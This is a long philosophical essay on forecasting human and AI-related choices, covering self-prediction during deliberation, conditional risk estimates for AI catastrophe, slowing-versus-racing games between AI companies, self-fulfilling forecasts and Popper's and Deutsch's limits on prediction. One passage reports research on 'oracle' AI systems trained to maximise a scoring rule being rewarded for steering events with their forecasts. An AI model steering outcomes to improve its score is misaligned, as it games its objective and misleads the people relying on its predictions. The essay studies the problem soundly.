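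Both men measured credences by betting prices. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates Spohn's argument with figures that can be applied to the diner. Suppose she mildly prefers red and would order white only for a gain of more than $4. A friend offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders white. She buys it, because she can then order white and gain $5. The friend then offers another ticket on white that costs $4 and pays $6. She declines, because she would gain only $2, even though each ticket costs two thirds of what it pays. That ratio would determine whether she bought tickets on rain, but when she bets on her own order, only the size of the gain matters, so no ratio can serve as her credence.

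Levi's argument concerns a diner who prefers red wine to white and is offered a ticket that pays $1 if she orders red. She can order red and collect, so she has no reason to refuse any price up to $1. If her fair price for the ticket equals her credence that she will order red, she must be certain that she will. Levi also held that an act is no longer an option for someone who is certain she won't do it. White wine is therefore no longer an option for her, and the same reasoning would eliminate every inferior option in every decision. A theory of rational choice is supposed to separate better options from worse ones, but there would be no worse options left. Levi avoided this conclusion by denying that the diner has a credence about what she will order.

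In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the assumption that a credence is always a fair betting price. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he expects he would still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet would change his chance of falling asleep, so it could not measure the confidence he had before. Bets on human extinction fail to measure credences for a different reason, but people still have credences about extinction. Hájek also points out that someone can be certain she will choose red and still be able to choose white. If that is right, the inferior options in Levi's argument remain available.

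Rabinowicz objects to an earlier step. Levi shows that the diner would accept buying the ticket and ordering red as a package, but not that she would buy the ticket by itself. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that the diner controls both parts of the package, so she has no room for such doubts. This is true of someone who has settled on the package, but it is less convincing for someone who is still deliberating, which is the case the thesis is about.

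There are also good reasons to think people do have these credences. Hájek's diner judges that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. Someone weighing two job offers becomes more likely to accept one when the dean raises the salary by $10,000, even though she is still undecided. If we ruled out these credences, we would have to rule out many others too. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had no credence about where he will go, he could have none about whether she will worry. By the same reasoning, a president deliberating about a treaty could have no credence about how the stock market will react to her decision.

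The philosopher James Joyce, who also rejected the thesis, thought that a deliberating person has evidence about her choice that nobody else has. As Hájek puts it, her own will overrides her record of past choices. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of this dispute is about words. The thesis holds on a betting account of credences like Ramsey's, but a trivial extension of the account makes it fail. Joyce's rejection depends on how he uses words like "intention" and "belief".

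It is plausible that the dispute is verbal, because the two sides agree about what matters most for a decision. Spohn also argued that the diner needs to know how much she would enjoy each wine, and that the probability of her ordering it is irrelevant to the comparison. Levi likewise evaluated an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that the person takes it. Hájek replies that some decision theories do use credences about one's own acts, and that such credences have other uses even if decisions don't need them. So the diner may keep her 70% credence that she will order red, but it would be odd for her to order red because of it.

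### Whether to, and whether one will

Vavova, in a published comment on Hájek, describes the thesis slightly differently, as a ban on taking into account predictions of what one will do. This version is easier to refute. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives the example of a player who throws a match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. A sensible person also considers whether she is likely to forget her password before relying on remembering it.

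Hieronymi distinguishes between asking whether a player *will* lose and asking whether *to* lose. Anyone can ask whether she will lose, and the answer depends on evidence such as the strength of her opponent. Only the player can settle whether to lose, which depends on what she would gain by it. The questions call for different kinds of reasons, and answering one does not answer the other. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will make him decide to go for a walk. He believes them, but he still has to decide to go, and he will do so for reasons such as wanting fresh air.

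People often confuse predicting an outcome with being resigned to it. Hieronymi thinks that resignation makes sense when our efforts cannot change an outcome, regardless of how certain the outcome is. A patient with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of hers can affect. The outcome is uncertain, but all she can do is plan around it. By contrast, a woman may be certain that she will marry her partner, even though the wedding depends entirely on a decision she still has to make. Someone with a 15% credence in an AI catastrophe could be resigned to that risk or treat it as something people can still change. Which attitude is appropriate depends on how much of the 15% people can change, and who can change it.

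### What a single figure hides

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute who previously worked on quantum computing, takes the risk from AI seriously but refuses to give a probability of doom. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls the concept "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on people's choices. He argues that some choices would make doom almost inevitable within decades, while others would make it extremely unlikely. Nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could probably cause it without any AI. He became frustrated with the term after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices could not affect the result.

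A trivial case shows what bothers him. Suppose someone asks a woman sitting alone how likely she is to say the word "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An eavesdropper could estimate this from how often she talks to herself. She could too, but it is much quicker for her to decide whether to say it. If she answers "almost zero", she is probably right, because she has no reason to say it and doesn't intend to. But her confidence depends on that intention, and she could prove herself wrong by saying the word. An AI executive who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and carries on as before may have made a reasonable estimate, but he has only predicted the outcome, as the eavesdropper would, when he could also help decide it.

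A probability can be meaningful even when the outcome depends on our own choices, though it should not replace a decision. People ask whether their country will win a war, or whether an epidemic will overwhelm the hospitals, although both depend heavily on what people do. A hospital manager has to estimate admissions to know how many beds to prepare, even though the public might still decide to stay at home. But to advise the government on whether to close schools, she would need two estimates, one with the schools open and one with them closed.

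Nielsen makes estimates of this second kind himself. He thinks people are likely to build artificial superintelligence within three decades, unless there is a disaster or a major effort to slow down. In *Which Future?* (2026), he also argues that technology does not follow a nearly inevitable path. The number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ones our ideas and institutions lead us to explore. This shows that people have some choice over technology as a whole. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since a technology that many rich companies are trying to build is much harder to avoid than one nobody has thought of.

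The same separation of cases works for AI catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 2% if development slows and 20% if it does not. If the chance of slowing is 30%, the total risk is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.6%. Governments that could jointly impose a slowdown are choosing between 2% and 20%, so they don't need the 30% or the 14.6%. Slowing would reduce the risk by 18 percentage points. If they count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, they should slow down as long as the loss from delay is less than 18 units. The low chance of slowing is no reason for them to rule it out, because that chance depends on their own choice.

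The total can also hide why someone is calm. Suppose a woman accepts the 2% and the 20%, but is 95% sure that governments will see the danger and slow down. Her total is 2.9%. A man who thinks the risk is 2.9% whatever governments do has the same total. If governments decided to go faster, she would be alarmed and he would not. A minister who heard only the two totals might conclude that both advisers thought caution was unnecessary, even though the woman's low estimate depends on governments being cautious.

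The 2% and the 20% also have to be estimates of the risk that would result from each choice. The risk if governments bring about a slowdown may differ from the risk in the futures where a slowdown happens. A forecaster might arrive at 2% by imagining those futures, and in most of them the major powers may already trust each other, which would itself reduce the risk. If powers that distrusted each other imposed a slowdown anyway, the risk might fall only to 12%, and the benefit would be 8 points instead of 18.

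### Who "we" are

Nielsen writes of "choices we can make", but it is not obvious who would make them, since humanity has no government and holds no votes. A citizen who wants development to slow can write to her representative, join a campaign or change jobs. Suppose doing all of these raises the chance of slowing by 0.1 percentage points, from 30% to 30.1%. The total risk then falls by 18 × 0.001, or 0.018 points, from 14.6% to 14.582%. She can tell a friend that she puts the risk at about 15% without ignoring her own power to act, because her actions don't change the rounded figure.

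Most people must have far less influence than 0.1 points. If 700 people each had that much and their efforts simply added up, they could raise the chance of slowing from 30% to 100% by themselves. But a tiny change in a large risk can still matter. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.018 points would save about 1.4 million lives on average. To judge whether her efforts are worthwhile, the citizen should compare that reduction with what her efforts require of her, rather than with the 14.6.

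The figure that matters varies a great deal with the person asking.

| Who is asking | What they can change | Figure that matters to them |
|---|---|---|
| A pension fund planning for the future | Nothing | Total risk of 14.6% |
| A citizen | Chance of slowing, from 30% to 30.1% | Reduction of 0.018 points |
| A leading AI company | Chance of slowing, from 30% to 35% | Reduction of 0.9 points |
| Governments that can impose a slowdown | Whether development slows | Reduction of 18 points |

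A campaigner might object that the citizen's row understates her influence. People who share her views and circumstances tend to reason as she does, so if she decides to write a letter, thousands of others probably will too. Her decision is then evidence about how many letters will arrive. Hájek describes a small version of this, in which a man believes that his twin, who faces the same decision, will choose whatever he chooses. Decision theorists disagree about whether the citizen may count the other letters in favour of writing her own, given that she does not cause them. A less controversial way to gain influence is to organise. An association of 100,000 members can decide things that none of them could decide alone, and its members can reasonably ask what difference all their letters would make together.

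The ban on predicting one's own choices also looks odd when applied to groups. Hájek notes that we treat groups as agents that deliberate, and even attribute credences to them, and he finds the thesis especially implausible in their case. A cabinet might spend months discussing a treaty while officials estimate a 70% chance that it will sign. The officials need an estimate like this to decide how many inspectors to start training. The cabinet can keep deliberating while they produce it, and the ministers can read it without treating it as an instruction. The ministers would be making a mistake only if they signed because the officials expected them to.

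### Forecasting people who are forecasting you

The company in the table cannot slow the whole industry by itself, so it has to consider what its rivals will do, and they have to consider what it will do. In 1982 the statistician Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that this is an ordinary decision under uncertainty. Each player should use whatever she knows about the other to assign probabilities to his possible moves, then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The game theorist John Harsanyi replied that this ignores important information. He argued that if two players know that they are both rational, each should work out what a rational opponent would do, including how the opponent would reason about her.

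Suppose two companies must each choose to slow down or race, with these invented payoffs for the first company. The second company's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 4*q* from slowing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing. Slowing is better only if *q* is above two thirds. Kadane and Larkey would have the company estimate *q* from its rival's past conduct, its finances and the temperament of its chief executive. Even Levi could accept this, since the company needs a probability only for its rival's choice, not its own.

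Harsanyi was right that *q* is unlike the chance of rain, because the rival is also estimating the company's intentions and acts partly on that estimate. But in this game rationality alone does not determine *q*. Each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so they could rationally both slow or both race. Harsanyi needed a further theory to choose between such outcomes, and he later developed one with the economist Reinhard Selten. A company whose rival has never heard of that theory would still need evidence about the rival to estimate *q*.

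Suppose both companies put *q* at 50%. Both will race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed. Neither has miscalculated. Better forecasting would not help them, because each would only become more confident that the other will race. They could do better by changing the situation, for instance with a binding agreement or inspectors they both trust. If they can make such an agreement, they no longer need *q*, because they can compare 4 with 2 and choose together.

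### The argument over pacing AI in 2026

AI companies and governments faced a choice of this kind in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own, but it could not do the same for the other two, which need other companies and governments to agree. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

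ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei can forecast Trump's position and perhaps influence it, but Trump decides it. If Trump justified his position by saying that the United States is unlikely to slow down, he would be using a prediction of his own conduct to justify that conduct. He could reasonably cite a prediction that China will not slow down, if he had also considered whether an American offer would make China more likely to do so.

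Companies can misuse predictions of their own conduct in a subtler way. Hieronymi discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen White, in which a man named Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later and so tells it now, while it will impress people. His prediction may be accurate, but he uses his weakness as an excuse to enjoy the benefits of giving in to it. A company would be reasoning like Pierre if it expected to abandon its safety commitments under pressure one day and so abandoned them now for the profits. White also describes a better Pierre, who makes the same prediction but reveals the secret early only because he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do more harm.

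Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This differs from Pierre's case because Anthropic's decision to pause now depends partly on what other companies do. If Anthropic could not affect their pace, it would have to plan around that pace, like the patient with the genetic condition. But seven months later its chief executive was asking those competitors to slow down with it, which makes sense only if he thought they might do so.

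## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An AI executive who says publicly that her rivals will never slow down may make them less likely to do so, because they read her interviews and may conclude that she intends to race. Some sceptics think this effect of forecasts on behaviour is the main problem with forecasting human choices, because a forecast that would have been right if nobody had heard it can turn out wrong once people react to it.

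In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it was about, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible. If he was right, the same problem applies to forecasts of an AI treaty.

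### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. He also described two countries that believe war between them is inevitable, arm against each other, and end up fighting.

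Merton mentioned the opposite case in a footnote. He called it the "suicidal prophecy", and most people now call it a self-defeating prophecy. For example, if a navigation app reports that a road is empty, drivers may switch to it and fill it.

Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false, but a forecast can also raise the chance of something that was already likely. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the chance of the event it concerns. It is self-fulfilling if publishing a higher figure makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if doing so makes the event less likely.

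### A forecast that is still correct after publication

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the risk of a serious AI accident. With invented figures, the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 6% if they take precautions. The higher the figure she publishes, the more likely they are to act. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that if she publishes a risk of *q*, the chance that they take precautions is also *q*. The true risk after publication is then

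f(*q*) = 0.30(1 − *q*) + 0.06*q* = 0.30(1 − 0.8*q*).

If she keeps her estimate to herself, governments do nothing and 30% is correct. If she publishes 30%, the risk falls to 22.8%. If she publishes 22.8%, governments worry less and the risk is 24.5%. Publishing 24.5% would give 24.1%, and further corrections settle at about 24.2%, which is still correct after governments react to it. She could have found this figure directly by solving *q* = 0.30(1 − 0.8*q*), which gives *q* = 0.30/1.24.

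Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that some forecast will be correct after publication whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a drawing of a square. The published forecast runs along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. On the diagonal rising from the bottom left, the forecast equals the result. The response is an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge. It cannot start below the diagonal or finish above it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct after publication.

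Simon was writing about election forecasts. Voters may move towards the party ahead in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or the one behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong these effects are. In either case, a correct forecast exists if the response is continuous, but a pollster who doesn't know how voters will respond can't work out which forecast is correct.

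In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how far people will believe her. Suppose the governments in our example take her only half as seriously as she thinks, so that if she publishes *q*, the chance that they take precautions is *q*/2. The correct public forecast is now 26.8%. If she publishes 24.2%, the true risk is 27.1%, so she is wrong by only about three percentage points. She could learn from such errors if she forecast the same thing every month, but not if she were forecasting a single treaty or catastrophe.

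### When the response jumps

Now suppose that the risk is 80% without emergency measures and 20% with them, and that governments will take the measures only if the published risk is 50% or more. The true risk is then 80% if the forecaster publishes anything below 50%, and 20% if she publishes 50% or more. No published forecast is correct, so Morgenstern was right in this case.

Economists have disagreed about how often a forecast that affects its own outcome can be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasters use a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

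The example also depends on the forecaster knowing exactly where the governments' threshold is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. If she publishes 50%, she thinks governments are as likely to act as not, so her own estimate of the risk is 50%, halfway between 80% and 20%. The governments will still either act or not, but she can publish 50% and continue to believe it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define the response this way, as what the forecaster would believe after making each possible forecast.

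If the jump goes the other way, there can be more than one correct forecast. Suppose the risk is 20% when the published forecast is below 50%, and 80% otherwise. Then forecasts of 20% and 80% are both correct.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The 60% forecast is unstable, because a newspaper that started at 55% and kept revising its forecast to match the probability it produced would drift down to 10%, while one that started at 65% would drift up to 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the newspaper has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either, although depositors would much rather it published 10%.

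### Predictions in machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict. In its example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on newer data. Our forecaster did much the same when she revised her forecast from 30% to 22.8% and then to 24.5%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the measure of error has certain mathematical properties and people do not respond too strongly to the model. Each of the forecaster's errors is only 24% as large as the one before. If each extra point she published lowered the risk by more than a point, her errors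 would grow with each correction.

They also distinguished between stable and optimal models. A model is stable if no other model would predict better in the conditions that it creates. It is optimal if no other model would predict better in the conditions that the other model would create. The forecaster's 24.2% is stable, but she can get a better expected Brier score by exaggerating. Her expected score is

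(*q* − f(*q*))² + f(*q*)(1 − f(*q*)).

The squared part is the penalty for publishing a figure that differs from the true risk. The rest is the uncertainty that would remain even if her figure were right, and for risks below 50% it shrinks as the risk falls. If she publishes 24.2%, the true risk matches, so the penalty is zero and her expected score is 0.183. If she publishes 28.4%, she frightens governments into reducing the risk to 23.2%. Her figure is then about five percentage points too high, but her expected score improves slightly to 0.181 because a rarer accident is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning about the world as it is.

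Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for every strictly proper rule, an event can depend on the forecast in ways that deny the self-consistent forecast the best expected score. They were partly concerned with proposed "oracle" AI systems, which would make predictions but not pursue goals of their own. Developers who trained such a system to maximise its score could end up rewarding it for steering events. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-consistent one, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

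*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) presents an efficient, randomized way to make forecasts that match outcomes on average even when the response jumps. In the emergency-measures example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between publishing 49% and 51%. Her average forecast would be 50%, and the accident would happen half the time. But the risk would be 80% whenever she published 49%, so anyone who relied on that figure would be badly misled. Perdomo himself gives an example in which such forecasts are about as inaccurate as any forecast could be, while a forecaster who announced 0% or 100% would be right 99% of the time.

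### Pessimism about cooperation

The two AI companies deciding whether to slow down or race are in a similar position to the bank's depositors. Each will slow only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If a forecaster they both trusted gave each a 90% chance of slowing, both might slow, and if she gave each a 10% chance, both might race, so either forecast could turn out to be right.

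Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" if they do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run and the two companies are trackers, while drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits. He finds that when nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is getting people to believe it. When there are many hermits, the main obstacle is working out what will happen.

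An executive's forecast has a further effect because she is one of the people who will decide. Suppose a man tells his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She may take this as a sign that he isn't committed to the marriage and reply that she would have said 14%, which gives him a reason to raise his own figure. If each reply is 10 points plus half of the previous figure, the next two are 17% and 18.5%, and the figures level off at 20%. If each reply instead adds 6 points, the figures keep rising, and the couple may well talk themselves into a divorce. They would do better to ask each other whether they both want to stay married.

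A marriage counsellor could give the couple the same 8% with less risk, because her estimate isn't evidence of what either of them intends. Likewise, an independent forecaster can say with less risk that AI companies probably won't slow down. An executive at one of those companies who says the same thing is in the husband's position, because her rivals will treat it as evidence about her own plans. If she would slow down provided that they did too, she should say so, because they can't infer it from a pessimistic forecast. She can still privately estimate how likely they are to agree, and she needs that estimate to decide how much effort to put into persuading them.

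### Why a heeded warning looks false

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later phased out most uses. The ozone layer was damaged but has begun to recover, and the much worse damage that scientists feared did not happen. Someone who remembers the fears and the outcome but not the restrictions could easily think the warning was a false alarm.

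Merton noticed the reverse mistake, in which people who spread a false rumour about a bank can point to its collapse as proof that they had been right. If we judge forecasters only by what happened, we will give too much credit to people whose forecasts were self-fulfilling and too little to people whose warnings worked.

Conditional forecasts reduce this problem. Suppose a scientist gives a 60% chance that governments will cut emissions of a harmful gas, a 10% chance of severe damage if they do, and an 80% chance of severe damage if they do not. We can score each damage forecast only if its condition is met. The table gives her Brier scores, where lower is better.

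| What happens | 60% chance of cuts | 10% chance of damage if cuts | 80% chance of damage if no cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts, no damage | 0.16 | 0.01 | Not scored |
| Cuts, damage | 0.16 | 0.81 | Not scored |
| No cuts, no damage | 0.36 | Not scored | 0.64 |
| No cuts, damage | 0.36 | Not scored | 0.04 |

If governments cut emissions and there is no damage, the forecaster scores well. A critic who remembered her 80% but forgot the condition would give her a score of 0.64 for the same outcome.

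Conditional forecasts are also easier to publish. In the example of the AI accident, the forecaster had to look for a single figure that would still be correct after governments reacted to it. She could instead publish two figures, a 30% risk without precautions and a 6% risk with them. Her readers' reactions would affect whether precautions were taken, but not the risk in either case.

Nobody can score the forecast for the path that governments did not take. A scientist who wanted cuts could say 99% instead of 80%, and if governments believed her and made the cuts, the exaggeration would never count against her. We can partly guard against this by checking her reasons and her other conditional forecasts, including those where people ignored the warning. With ozone, chemists could study the reactions in a laboratory, and scientists measured severe ozone loss over Antarctica while the gases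 were still accumulating. A preacher who says that prayer prevented the end of the world also claims that people heeded his warning, but he has no comparable evidence. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people who warned of one will need evidence of this kind to show that the restrictions made a difference.

### Private estimates

Morgenstern's argument concerns published forecasts and does not show that private credences are meaningless. It even seems to rely on them, since a sceptic who complains that publishing 30% lowers the risk to 22.8% has to accept that there was one probability before publication and another after it. Even when governments' response changes so abruptly with the published figure that every forecast is wrong, the forecaster can reasonably believe that the risk is 80% if she publishes 40% and 20% if she publishes 60%. Her only problem is that she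 cannot publish a figure that she would still believe after publishing it.

Private beliefs can sometimes affect events too. Merton describes a student who is convinced he will fail an exam, spends more time worrying than studying, and then does badly. He might have passed if he had expected to. For a student like this, a high credence in passing and a low one could each be self-consistent, and evidence about his ability might not determine which he should hold. But he can decide to study, and he can estimate his chances if he does. A head of government deciding whether to sign a treaty could face the same difficulty, since the outcome depends so much on her.

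Most people's estimates of the risk from AI could not noticeably change that risk. A report that might lead governments to ban a technology could, so it would be better for the report to give separate estimates of the risk with and without the ban.

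## Whether the effects of new knowledge can be foreseen

A forecaster can estimate the risk from AI separately with and without a ban, but both estimates depend on what engineers will discover in the meantime, which nobody knows. Some sceptics consider this a more basic obstacle than human choice, because we cannot list future discoveries in advance as we can list most of the choices open to a government.

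### Popper's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Karl Popper, the philosopher whom Masrani and Chugg follow. He used it against historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from laws of historical development. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was one of his examples. Popper had long called historicism a poor method, but in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he claimed to have refuted it. The core of his argument is:

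1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of human history.

He added that there can therefore be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

The first premise is hard to deny. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics. He also mentions Malthus, who used the farming knowledge of his day to predict mass starvation and could not know what people would later learn about producing food.

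Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone had worked out in 1957 exactly how the internet would function, the discovery would have been made in 1957. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. That proof leaves open whether someone else could predict them. A student can't know tomorrow's solution to a problem without solving it today, but her teacher may already know it. Humanity as a whole has no such teacher, so the limit seems to apply to us.

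Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then we do not know it now. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell his class that they cannot answer questions whose answers they don't know, but this would not show that his exam contains any such questions. Whether the future holds many surprises is a question of fact. The article argues that it probably does, because many past discoveries surprised people. That is a good reason to expect more surprises, but a forecaster can account for it by being less confident.

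Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions, and he ruled out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. So anyone who applies his argument to AI has to judge which questions new knowledge will affect, and how much.

### Deutsch's extension to probabilities

Popper was attacking people who claimed to know what would happen. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance claims much less. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch extended Popper's argument to such estimates. Noah's *The Unknowable Future* quotes Deutsch's statement that "no good explanation" can predict even the probability of an outcome if new knowledge will significantly affect it. He uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can yet know.

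Deutsch was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette and given civilisation about an even chance of surviving this century. (A commenter in *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a discussion of a 2011 talk by Deutsch, points out that Rees spoke of surviving "without a serious setback", which is a weaker claim.) In Russian roulette, Deutsch says, we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and nothing the player thinks will change them, whereas the fate of civilisation depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. People in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power, so they did not even consider it unlikely.

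He developed this example in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy. If the forecaster had magically learned about nuclear power, he might have predicted that people would burn much less fossil fuel and that there would be no global warming. He would have been wrong again, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

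For the same reason, Deutsch rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. But he accepts a probability for some asteroid strikes. Astronomers can work out the chance that something from the asteroid belt will strike us within a thousand years, because they have a good explanation of how objects there move.

That probability also depends on new knowledge. Deutsch wants people to develop ways of deflecting asteroids, and if they succeed, an asteroid on course for the Earth may miss it. The astronomers' figure is therefore the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. Forecasters could give a similar figure for AI, such as the chance that people lose control of a very capable system if safety methods don't improve. Such an estimate is logically possible, but the evidence for it would be weaker because forecasters would have a much weaker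 theory to derive it from.

Deutsch told Walker that humans could affect even the orbit of Mars, since we might learn how to move the planet and want to. He still thinks we can predict its orbit, because moving the planet would take extreme changes in the human condition. This is sensible, but it looks very much like a judgement that such changes are unlikely. If he can make that judgement about Mars, he needs a further reason why nobody can make a less confident judgement about AI.

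Deutsch also reasons about unknown discoveries himself in *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book. He retells the story of a prisoner who postpones his execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner reasons that the king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also think of an escape he cannot imagine today, and that only one of these possibilities has to happen, even if each is unlikely. This is a good argument, and it relies on probability. If there are 20 independent ways out, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Rees similarly argued that no single disaster has to be probable, because we need to be unlucky only once. It is hard to see why this reasoning should be valid for escapes but not for disasters.

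Deutsch thinks that prophecy leads to pessimism, because people imagine the future using only the knowledge they have today. In the discussion of his talk, one commenter replies that anyone who knows her estimates are too pessimistic should adjust them. She can give some probability to a "technological solution that does away with problem X" without knowing what the solution is. But discoveries can also create unforeseen dangers. In 1900, for example, nobody had conceived of the hydrogen bomb.

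Another commenter proposes forcing Deutsch to bet on a claim, letting him choose his side, and varying the payoffs until he is indifferent between the two sides. Like the ticket prices for the treaty, this would show that he can have a credence about a future discovery, but it would not show that the credence is worth consulting.

### Vinge's narrower claim

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that once machines are more intelligent than people, they will drive further progress, including the creation of still more intelligent machines. He called this change the technological singularity and argued that our ways of thinking about the future will no longer apply after it. We would be like an animal trying to foresee what people will do.

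Popper's argument applies to all of science. If it rules out any estimate of the effects of AI, it also rules out estimates of how many people will die of cancer in 2060 or what it will cost to cut carbon emissions, since both depend on discoveries, and few sceptics about AI would go that far. Vinge's argument is limited to what happens after someone has built one particular technology, so it gives us no reason to stop estimating whether companies will build such machines or whether governments will stop them. Vinge himself wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also named human extinction as a possible result, so he did not think its effects were completely unforeseeable.

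### What we can know about a discovery before anyone makes it

Both arguments are strongest against people who claim to know the content of a discovery. But we may know that something is possible, or roughly when it will arrive, without knowing how it will work. Mises Wire notes that people in the early twentieth century predicted television before they knew how to make a television set.

Deutsch gives a better example. In about 1870, when nobody knew whether Antarctica was land or frozen sea, Jules Verne argued in a novel that there must be a continent there. There were more icebergs near the South Pole than the North Pole, and icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. Deutsch admires this as an explanation, but it was also a correct prediction of what explorers would find decades later.

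Physics can give similar support to a forecast about machines. Deutsch holds that if the laws of physics permit something, only a lack of knowledge can prevent people from achieving it. Masrani accepts in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that a computer could in principle compute anything the brain can. Together these views imply that machines with human intellectual abilities are possible, but not when they might be built.

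The date of a discovery is harder to predict. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though nobody knew the problem better. He took a final look at why his approach had failed and suddenly saw how to make it work.

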